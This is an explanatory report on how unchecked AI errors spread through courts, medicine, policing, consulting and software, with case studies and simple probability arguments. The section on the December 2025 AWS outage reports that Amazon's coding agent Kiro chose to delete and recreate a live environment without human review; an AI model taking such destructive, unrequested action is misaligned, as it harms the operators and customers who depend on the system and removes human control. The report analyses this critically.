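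Models can also state their uncertainty in words. Spatharioti and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance, although the exact wording mattered. These phrases don't help the reader decide what to check if they appear just as often with right answers as with wrong ones. Liu and colleagues point to poor calibration as the main weakness of this approach. In research by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between how much users trusted the answers and how accurate the answers were.

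General warnings are among the easiest remedies to add, but they have the weakest support. In a trial with medical students that Blanchard and colleagues cite, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how students used its diagnostic advice. By contrast, telling people where a particular system tends to fail improved error detection in three kinds of task. A council might therefore do better to tell its staff "this tool often gives last year's savings limits" than to remind them that AI makes mistakes.

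Some designs require people to make their own judgement before they see the model's answer. This should help, because people have a reason to check when the two differ. These designs belong to a broader family called "cognitive forcing functions". Blanchard and colleagues' comparison includes a study that used such functions for nutrition decisions, but they do not report the size of the effect, so it is hard to rank this remedy against highlighting or pay with feedback. Liu and colleagues warn that such designs demand extra mental effort and may lead people to reject good advice.

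### Why an explanation can persuade without helping

Asking a model to explain its answer can make people more likely to accept a wrong one. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included links to sources or when the explanation was visibly inconsistent.

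An explanation is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers come with convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. In terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before × P(convincing explanation | right answer) / P(convincing explanation | wrong answer)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and it gives a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise a reader's confidence in an answer only from 90% to about 90.5%, because the odds that the answer is right rise from 9:1 to 9.5:1. A reader who feels certain after reading the explanation has been persuaded by very weak evidence.

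Suppose the reader opens the cited source, and sources support 90% of the model's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. If the source supports the answer, the odds that the answer is right rise to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If it doesn't, the odds fall to even, and the reader knows to look further.

In the SUV experiment, the researchers had instructed the tool to show its work, so a reader could follow the division of cargo space by length. But the answer could be wrong even when the arithmetic was correct, because the error was in the cargo figure. Explanations did help in Vasconcelos and colleagues' hard mazes, where participants could compare the suggested path with the maze.

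### How far the results apply to work

The stakes in these experiments were tiny, and people might well check more when an error could do real harm. Many participants also had little to check against. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, so their acceptance rates mostly measure whether people can catch an error by thinking. A worker who looks up the relevant statute has a better chance of catching the error.

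Studies that plant errors also miss failures that arise from the interaction between the person and the model. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios, most of them with help from a language model. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than those who used their usual resources. The models are now old, but the gap shows that people can reach wrong answers even with a model that answers correctly on its own.

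Shaw and Nave planted errors in about half of the answers in their experiments, and Marcoccia and colleagues planted them in nearly all of theirs. Both rates are far higher than most operators would tolerate. People who see frequent errors have more chances to become suspicious, so workers using a model that is wrong 2% of the time might accept an even larger share of its errors. But Shaw and Nave chose especially tempting wrong answers, and many errors at work will be easier to spot, which could make that share smaller.

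A high error rate also makes remedies look more useful than they would be with a good model. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the rise in rejection of wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3% means that people reject about 110 more errors. If only 50 are wrong, they reject about 11 more, and wrongly replacing 12 of the 950 right answers would more than cancel the gain. Shaw and Nave did not find that pay and feedback made people reject more right answers, but Marcoccia and colleagues could hardly have detected such an effect, because their model gave almost no right answers to reject.

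## How an unchecked error reaches people who never used the model

In most of these experiments, a wrong answer could affect only the person who accepted it. At work, that person usually passes the answer on. A lawyer puts it in a court filing or a doctor sends it to a patient, and someone who never used the model acts on it. Little in the filing or message shows where the error came from.

### What each handover removes

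When a model's answer first appears, the user can also see clues to its origin, such as the product's name, the question they typed, any hedges or links in the reply, and often a notice that the model makes mistakes. They can also ask again and see whether the answer changes.

Most of this context is lost when the user reuses the answer. They copy the part they need and leave the question and the notice in the chat window. They may delete "this may have changed recently" because it sounds weak in a formal letter. Then they adjust the tone and add a sentence of their own, which makes the text sound more like them but no more accurate.

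When a statement carries a signature or letterhead, the reader judges it by the standing of the law firm or hospital, not by the reliability of a model they don't know about. This used to be sensible. A lawyer who cited a case had almost certainly found it somewhere, so the citation was evidence of some work. With a model, a lawyer can produce a citation without having seen the case.

A reviewer may then read the document for its argument and tone, and assume that the author looked up the facts. The author may have been less careful because a reviewer was going to read it. Let a be the chance that the author finds an error and r the chance that the reviewer does. If the two checks are independent, the chance that the error gets past both is

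(1 − a) × (1 − r)

Suppose two people check a document and their misses are independent. If each finds 60% of the errors, 16% get through. If each relies on the other and finds only 20%, 64% get through, compared with 40% for one careful person working alone. In both cases, the recipient sees a document that two people approved.

The recipient has only the final version and can't tell which sentences came from a model. If they repeat the error in their own letter, anyone who traces it back will probably stop at the organisation that signed the original.

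### Fake citations in court

The best evidence of errors travelling this way comes from the courts, largely because Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of cases. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, published a more detailed breakdown. It counted 2,184 cases in the 10 October version, 1,492 of them in the United States.

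Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds, or implies, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. In one Kansas case, the judge warned a man about his brief without establishing whether it contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's citation checker found at least two.

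People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases in Vaquill's count (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The pattern in Britain is similar. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) is a barrister's collection of confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and 64% of its entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves.

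Most of the lawyers work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases up to October 2025, which involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers, and two were firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. A solo lawyer often has no reviewer, so an error can go straight from the model to the court. But Pfefferkorn did not compare these shares with small firms' share of all filings, so they don't show that small firms are more careless.

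The penalties are usually mild. Of the 50 decisions that Charlotin listed for 9 to 23 January 2026, 21 included a warning. Other judges struck out filings or referred lawyers to their professional body, and one ordered a lawyer to have staff read the transcript of the hearing about the error. Vaquill found a dollar amount in only 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. Some of these amounts are opponents' legal fees rather than fines.

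The largest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case. Someone had deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a coverup.

### How a fake case got into the legal databases

The first high-profile American case, *Mata v. Avianca*, shows how an error can gain authority even after someone has exposed it. In June 2023, Judge Castel in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited invented cases. He found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements to the court.

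One of the inventions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a federal appeals court decision. Castel attached a copy to his opinion, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, then loaded the full text of the fake case along with the opinion. They also turned the fake case's citations into links, which led to other fake cases.

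Within days, both services had replaced the text with an image of the fake case and added disclaimers. The correction seems to have worked. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a disciplinary case about the dangers of hallucinations. But this was probably the most closely watched fake case in the country, and a law librarian wrote to the companies about it the morning after the ruling.

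A court can also excuse someone for passing on an error because it came from a trusted source. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's declaration cited a criminal case that did not exist. The court found that the mistake came from relying on Bloomberg Law, another commercial research service, and declined to impose sanctions.

### Errors in judges' own orders

In 2025, two federal judges issued orders that contained AI errors. Henry Wingate in Mississippi paused a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools, and Julien Neals in New Jersey ruled in an unrelated case. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the orders misquoted state law, named people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

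Both judges withdrew their orders after litigants pointed out the errors, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. They explained the cause in letters to the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, who had asked whether they or their staff had used AI. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. FedScoop reported that law clerks in both courts had used AI to draft orders that went onto the docket (the court's official record) before anyone reviewed them.

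A fake citation in a lawyer's brief does its main damage only if the judge accepts it. A judge's order binds people at once, and a mistake in it is already past the point where a court would normally catch it. The litigants in Judge Wingate's case could object because they knew what they had said and which law they were arguing about, but a school or parent reading his order would have had much less reason to doubt it.

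Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. This remedy is well designed because the reviewer no longer has to assume that the author found the cases. Neals banned law clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions and orders, and added several levels of review. A ban is harder to enforce, since a finished draft may look the same whether or not AI was used.

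The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that Grassley had also asked both judges to put their original orders back on the docket to preserve a transparent history of the courts' actions. When an organisation replaces a faulty document without keeping the original, people who relied on the original may struggle to show what it said.

### Why courts find these errors

Each side in a lawsuit has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. Exposing a fake case weakens the opponent's argument, embarrasses their lawyer, and may also bring in money. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

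A reader with access to a legal database can check in minutes whether a cited case exists, and if it isn't there, an innocent explanation is unlikely. A misdescribed case takes longer to catch, because someone has to read it and may then disagree about what it means. Judges find some of the fakes themselves. One magistrate judge in New York discovered that five of the cases a plaintiff cited did not exist, and then had to research the law on AI misconduct for what should have been a routine motion.

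The judge's ruling is usually public, so researchers like Charlotin can collect it. Few other workplaces have an opponent with a reason to look for the same error, an easy way to check for it and a public record of the result.

Even so, courts seldom establish which model was responsible. Of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, Charlotin's database lists the tool as "Implied" in 321 and "Unidentified" in 145, or 79% together. A judge can punish a lawyer for citing a nonexistent case without knowing which tool produced it, but the provider and other users of that tool then learn very little from the ruling.

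### What the count can't show

The database can't reveal how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many errors went unnoticed. The number of cases is roughly

N × e × c

where N is the number of filings prepared with AI, e is the share that contain hallucinated material, and c is the chance that a court notices and writes about it. Charlotin can count only the product of the three.

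This makes the recent decline in logged cases hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth as of Robert's November article. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. That is plausible, since e should fall as models invent fewer cases, and N has probably not fallen. But c may also have fallen if the remaining errors are harder to spot.

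Suppose 1,000 filings in one quarter cite an invented case and courts expose 40% of them, producing 400 decisions. In a later quarter, 1,000 filings are again faulty, but half misdescribe a real case instead. Courts still expose 40% of the invented cases but only 10% of the misdescribed ones. The number of decisions falls to 250, although just as many filings are wrong. The latest figures may also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

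The count is also an unreliable guide to where cases occur. The United States accounts for 68% of the cases in the October version, but Charlotin says his coverage there is particularly strong because court information is more accessible. People who work with these cases disagree about how serious the problem is. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered, but Lee says the problem remains significant, having expected better technology to solve it by now.

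An audit of scientific papers suggests how fake citations could be measured better. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were hallucinated. Preprint servers and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Papers and court filings are too different to estimate the number in courts from this result, but the audit shows that people can miss most fake citations even in documents whose readers are supposed to look them up.

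### AI-drafted messages to patients

More than 100 American health systems already use AI to help doctors answer patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The model drafts a reply, and the doctor can edit it. The patient receives the message from the doctor and often sees only the final version.

In a simulation published in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 such drafts. Four contained serious errors. One got the name of a medicine wrong, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

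In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. A patient who received one of these edited replies might recognise the doctor's phrasing and trust the advice more. A hospital that measured checking by counting edits would also have counted these doctors as careful.

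The study was small and no real patient was at risk, so the exact rates may not hold in practice. The doctors might have been more careful with patients they knew. But they understood the task well, and the missed blood clot and ketoacidosis were omissions, which are hard to notice in an otherwise sensible reply. A worried parent who reads that their child probably has a stomach bug is even less likely to notice what is missing.

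### AI-written clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. An error in that note can mislead many other people, such as a specialist or pharmacist who reads it months later and treats it as the doctor's record of what happened.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, measured errors in a pilot at the University of California, Davis. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. They found hallucinations in 11.5% of the rated drafts and omissions in 18%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. These errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes.

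If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had an error that serious. This estimate covers what the scribe wrote, not what stayed in the records, because doctors could correct the drafts. The true share may have been higher, since the doctors could report only errors they noticed. The software is now more than two years old, and newer scribes may do better.

Taylor and colleagues also had editing data for 960 notes, and doctors left 14.9% of them unchanged. Leaving a note unchanged isn't necessarily careless, because 68% of the rated drafts had no reported problems and needed no correction. The editing data don't show whether a doctor read the note and found nothing wrong or approved it unread.

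Newer scribes still make errors that a later reader couldn't detect. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial products on 142 consultations. *The Third Listener* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes one test consultation in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace. One scribe recorded that the clinician had applied the thumb splint. The note was plausible, and only someone who had been in the room or had a recording could have known it was wrong.

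### Who is in a position to notice

In medicine, the person affected by an unchecked error is often the patient. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, had found AI scribes getting diagnoses and drug names wrong, and that patients were often the ones who noticed. One patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", but the scribe had dropped "null".

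Patients can catch some errors by remembering the conversation. One scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The patient could spot that error if they saw the note. But they would struggle to recognise a wrong dose or a missing warning, because they rely on the doctor to know these things. In a lawsuit, by contrast, the opposing side usually has the expertise to find a fake case and a reason to look for one.

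The harm is also harder to recognise in medicine than in law, where a reader who can't find a cited case in any law report knows that something went wrong. If a patient gets worse after a bad reply, the illness is an obvious explanation, and neither the patient nor the next doctor may think to check the message. Even if they find the error, medical records are confidential, so outside researchers can't collect such errors the way Charlotin collects court rulings.

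## How the cause of a failure goes unrecorded, unnamed or denied

Someone who finds an error may not know what caused it. The operator may not know either, or may know and correct the error without mentioning the cause. In other cases the operator names a cause that other people dispute, which happens easily because most failures have more than one cause. Three cases are well documented, involving a police force, a consulting firm and a technology company. They are unusual because outsiders kept asking questions until some explanation came out.

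### The operator does not know

Birmingham City Council banned travelling fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from the football match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The council followed the advice of its safety advisory group, which acted on a recommendation from West Midlands Police. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, described this sequence in a statement to MPs, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026).

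The force also gave the group a written report for a meeting on 24 October. The report described Maccabi's most recent match in the UK as a game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

The Home Affairs Committee, a group of MPs who oversee policing, questioned the chief constable, Craig Guildford, on 1 December. One member, Paul Kohler, suggested that the force had put the result of an AI search straight into its report. Guildford replied, "No, not at all", according to *Police chief admits misleading MPs*. On 6 January 2026 he told the committee, "We do not use AI." He said an officer had searched football intelligence systems, found nothing and then "basically Googled" for earlier matches, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

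By then, inspectors were also examining the force's evidence. The Sunday Times had reported in November that Dutch police did not recognise parts of it, and four days later Mahmood asked the chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, for a quick review. Guildford told the inspectors too that the force had not used AI for the report. But Cooke (2026) wrote in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that another interviewee had traced the match to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

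Guildford then wrote to the committee to correct the evidence. He had learned about Copilot on Friday 9 January, three days after the second hearing, while preparing material for the inspectors. In extracts that Radio Royal published, he wrote that he had "understood and been advised" that the match came from a Google search, and that his belief was "honestly held".

On Guildford's account, the head of the force did not know the cause, although at least one other person in it did by the time the inspectors asked. This often happens in large organisations. A chief constable relies on what colleagues pass on, which may itself be a summary of what someone else told them. People also type questions into Copilot much as they do into a search engine, so an officer who says "I searched online" could mean Copilot or a search engine, and a colleague could easily repeat it as "Google". This is only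 a possible explanation, but it does not require anyone to have been dishonest.

Good records might have corrected the story sooner. Cooke saw no evidence that officers had made notes at the time for several key documents, and found that they had written records long afterwards. One officer had thrown away handwritten notes of a meeting with Dutch police after turning them into an email. Some of the material in the October report had also bypassed the force's intelligence unit, whose staff might have asked for a source. If Guildford's description of the search was otherwise right, the officer already had one warning, because police systems contained nothing about the match. Checking West Ham's fixture list would have taken a minute or two and settled whether the match had happened.

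The invented match was relevant to the ban, but calling it the reason overstates its role. The advisory group first recommended the ban on 16 October, eight days before it received the report, and Cooke found that the force's oral briefing that day did not include the report's new errors. The match therefore can't have persuaded the group at that meeting. But Cooke thought these errors would already have been in the minds of the commanders who recommended the ban, and the group's chair had promised to use the written report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

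Cooke also listed eight inaccuracies in the report and traced only this one to Copilot. Most of the others exaggerated disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. The force wrote that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers, but their commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. The force also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. Dutch police said one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group.

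Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs, had influenced the force's assessment. Blaming everything on a hallucination would have hidden that bias. But in February 2026 the committee reported that Copilot had led to further inaccurate evidence (Harris, 2026, *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*). Some errors that seemed to be human in January may therefore have come from the model.

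Guildford left the force after Mahmood told MPs that she had lost confidence in him as chief constable. In March, the new head of the force confirmed that officers still could not use Copilot, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026).

The police watchdog for England and Wales, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, announced on 26 August 2026 that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It saw an indication that Guildford may have failed to scrutinise the October report properly (IOPC, 2026). Its summary of the case against Guildford does not mention the evidence to MPs. It is also examining an allegation that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog did not say whether the staff member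 knew at the time that the information was wrong.

None of these are findings, and the watchdog stressed that its notices do not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings. Cooke, who was inspecting the force rather than investigating individuals, had seen no sign that officers acted with malign intent.

### The operator corrects the error without naming the cause

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its welfare penalties, such as pauses in unemployment payments. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The department's *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025) includes a list of formatting problems that an official sent Deloitte three days before the date on the final report. The list included eleven footnotes with broken links, most caused by a stray space in the web address.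 A check for broken links could not detect an invented book cited without a link.

The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book outside her field. Rudge had never heard of the book and concluded that it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*; price in US dollars). He alerted journalists, and the Australian Financial Review sent questions on 22 August.

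Deloitte told the department that day that the problems were "limited to the footnotes and reference list only", according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. Five days later, the newspaper asked about a quotation that the report attributed to a court case on "robo-debt", an unlawful Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order as the source, but the order had no such paragraphs.

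Deloitte had an explanation for both problems by 2 September, when it wrote a confidential letter to a different department, the Department of Finance (*FOI 25-26/084*, 2025). Near the end of the project, Deloitte's staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, for two "publishing related tasks": turning a list of sources with draft citations into complete citations in the right style, and shortening a summary of the robo-debt case. An investigation had confirmed that the tools produced errors in the citations. Staff had reviewed the output but caught only some of the errors.

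If a draft citation lacks a title or page number, a model asked to complete it may supply one that only looks right. The staff probably thought of completing citations as formatting, and someone who checks only the style of the result will approve it.

Deloitte also wrongly wrote in this letter that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. On 8 September, Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at that department, replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never told the department that AI was the cause. Her letter is in another release, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025). Deloitte corrected its statement to the finance department on 12 September, HRD reports.

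On Friday 3 October, before a long weekend in much of Australia, the employment department posted a revised report that corrected the references and removed the false quotation. A new passage in the methodology section disclosed the use of a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, running on the department's own systems. The department had approved this tool for analysing computer code. The passage did not mention that ChatGPT and MyAssist had been used on the citations, so the public learned of one use of AI but not the one linked to the failure.

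By disclosing only the approved tool in the passage, Deloitte drew suspicion onto the code analysis. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, quote Rudge calling the passage a "confession" and arguing that nobody could trust the recommendations because an AI had done the core analysis. Rudge was right that AI had invented the references, but in its letter Deloitte attributed the errors to tools used for a task other than the code analysis.

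Tadros and Karp also report, from an unnamed source, that an internal Deloitte review had linked the problems to human error and reached no conclusion about AI. This seems inconsistent with the September letter, although Deloitte carried out more than one review and the source may have meant a different one. On 14 October, Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The apology (Deloitte, 2025) does not mention AI. It is accurate, since a proper review would have caught the fake books, but readers could not learn from it what the reviewers had failed to check.

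Deloitte repaid A$97,587.11, the last instalment of its fee and about 22% of the total. Rishniw had asked for the money because the report was below standard and Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. The firm maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations were unaffected, and the department kept the recommendations unchanged.

Even if the findings were sound, people need to know what caused the fake footnotes so they can tell where else to look for errors. If the department had known on 22 August that staff had also used AI to shorten the court summary, it could have checked that summary before a journalist did. Rudge pointed out that the revised report sometimes replaced one fake reference with several real ones, and took this as a sign that the original claims had not rested on any particular source.

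The finance department did know the cause, and it looked beyond the one report. In October it wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year, and asked the firm how it knew that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere". amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of an Australian Financial Review article, describes these letters. Staff who use a chatbot to finish citations on one project may well do it on the next, whereas a typing mistake would have given the department little reason to write to anyone else. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

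### The operator and others disagree about the cause

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending. It affected one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the cause in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

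Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Someone had given a role too much access, and Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption and that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It did not address the claim that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment.

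The two sides also disagreed about whether a second AI-related outage had occurred. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but an AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place in another part of Amazon. Amazon was therefore disputing where the event happened, though a casual reader could have thought it was denying that the event happened.

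A similar argument followed in March, after Amazon's retail website had four serious failures in a week. In one, customers could not check out or see prices for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes Amazon's briefing note for a meeting of its retail engineers on 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also listed new uses of generative AI that still lacked established safeguards.

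Someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, credits this detail to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions, while a later article, Fortune (2026), credits CNBC. An editor might have removed the claim because it was wrong, unconfirmed or embarrassing. Comparing the two versions won't reveal which, so the deletion proves little, even though it looks bad.

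In its second rebuttal, published on 11 March, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon still maintained that the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's mistake spread further than they should have. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

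The briefing note and Amazon's rebuttal could both be largely true because they cover different things. Amazon was describing outages from a single week, while the original note covered a trend that went back to the third quarter of 2025, according to Roytburg. An engineer who acts on a chatbot's advice has also made an AI-assisted change, even without using AI-written code. The Financial Times acknowledged that the note did not identify the incidents it referred to, so the note does not establish that AI caused the six-hour failure. Amazon attributed that failure to a faulty software deployment.

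The accounts of what Amazon did next are harder to reconcile. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who called the meeting, had written that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. Both accounts can be right only if the rule already existed, or if Treadwell proposed it and Amazon never adopted it.

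### Why "user error" and "AI error" can describe one event

If the Financial Times' sources are right, the December failure happened because Kiro chose to delete the environment and the access settings allowed it. Had either been different, Cost Explorer would have kept running. Both therefore pass the lawyers' "but-for" test, which counts something as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Amazon can truthfully call the event a user error, but it doesn't follow that the error was "not AI", because Amazon's critics can also truthfully call it an AI error.

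Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the same problem is about what is possible. To judge how much the AI contributed, one also needs to know how likely the problem was with and without it. Let q₁ be the chance that the agent makes a damaging change during a task, and q₂ the chance that an engineer with the same access would do so. Over many similar tasks, the share of the agent's failures that Amazon would have avoided by using engineers is

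(q₁ − q₂) / q₁

Suppose the agent makes a damaging change in 4 of every 1,000 tasks and an engineer makes one in 1 of every 1,000. Over 10,000 tasks, the agent causes 40 failures and engineers would have caused 10, so using engineers would have avoided 75% of the failures. If correct access settings would have blocked all of these changes, whoever made them, then fixing the settings would have avoided 100% of the failures.

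These shares add up to 175% because some failures need two causes. Removing either cause would prevent such a failure, so it counts towards both. The fault for an outage may therefore not divide into one percentage for the AI and another for the user.

The formula can also give a result in Amazon's favour. If engineers make damaging changes as often as the agent does, the share is zero and the agent added no risk per task, though it may do more tasks in a day. If engineers make them more often, using the agent prevents failures overall, even though it was involved in this one. Amazon gave no such rates in either rebuttal.

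The most important fact about the December interruption is what the engineers asked Kiro to do. If they told it to rebuild the environment, it followed a bad instruction. If they asked it to fix a small fault and it chose to delete everything, that choice matters much more. It also matters whether anyone saw and approved the planned deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention. If so, nobody misread a warning, because someone had already decided that no person needed to check the agent's work.

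If an engineer making the same change by hand would have needed a colleague's approval, the agent had bypassed a check that applied to people. Otherwise, the missing check was a weakness that Amazon had before it used Kiro. Amazon made peer review mandatory afterwards, which suggests that at least some changes to live systems had not required it.

The cause of the March incident depends on what the outdated wiki contained. If the page clearly gave an old procedure, an engineer who read it directly might have made the same mistake, and the main fault was that nobody had updated the page. But Amazon wrote that the tool "inferred" the advice, which could mean that it drew a conclusion the page did not support and so added an error of its own. Even if the tool repeated the page correctly, it may have hidden a useful clue, since an engineer looking at the wiki might have noticed that the last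 edit was years old. A record of the exchange would help to settle this, as would knowing whether the tool showed the engineer its source and the date.

The most useful label also depends on who needs it. For the team that runs Amazon's website, "user error" points to a good remedy, because restricting access reduces the damage from any mistake, human or not. But Amazon also sells AI agents to its cloud customers, whose access settings and staff differ from its own. A customer deciding how much freedom to give an agent needs to know how often it deletes things that nobody asked it to delete, and can't learn that from the label "user error".

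## Why an operator may keep the cause to itself

An operator that traces a failure to a model can usually repair the damage without mentioning the model. Disclosing the cause may expose the operator to more claims, a dispute with its insurer and less trust from customers. If the operator says nothing, outsiders often can't tell whether it is hiding the cause or never found it.

### Liability for a wrong answer

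In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked in the same reply gave the correct rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights to Toronto and back, and applied for a partial refund.

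*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reports that when Moffatt sent a screenshot, an Air Canada representative admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, that it could not be liable for a chatbot's answers. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot's answers, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

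The sum is trivial for an airline, but other customers may have received the same answer. If 2,000 passengers had each lost as much as Moffatt did, a public admission could have led to claims worth C$1.3 million. An operator in that position saves money by treating each complaint as an isolated case. In National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, the lawyer Barry Sookman asked whether Air Canada would have been better off settling, and noted that it may have tried. A settlement would have left no published decision for other passengers to find.

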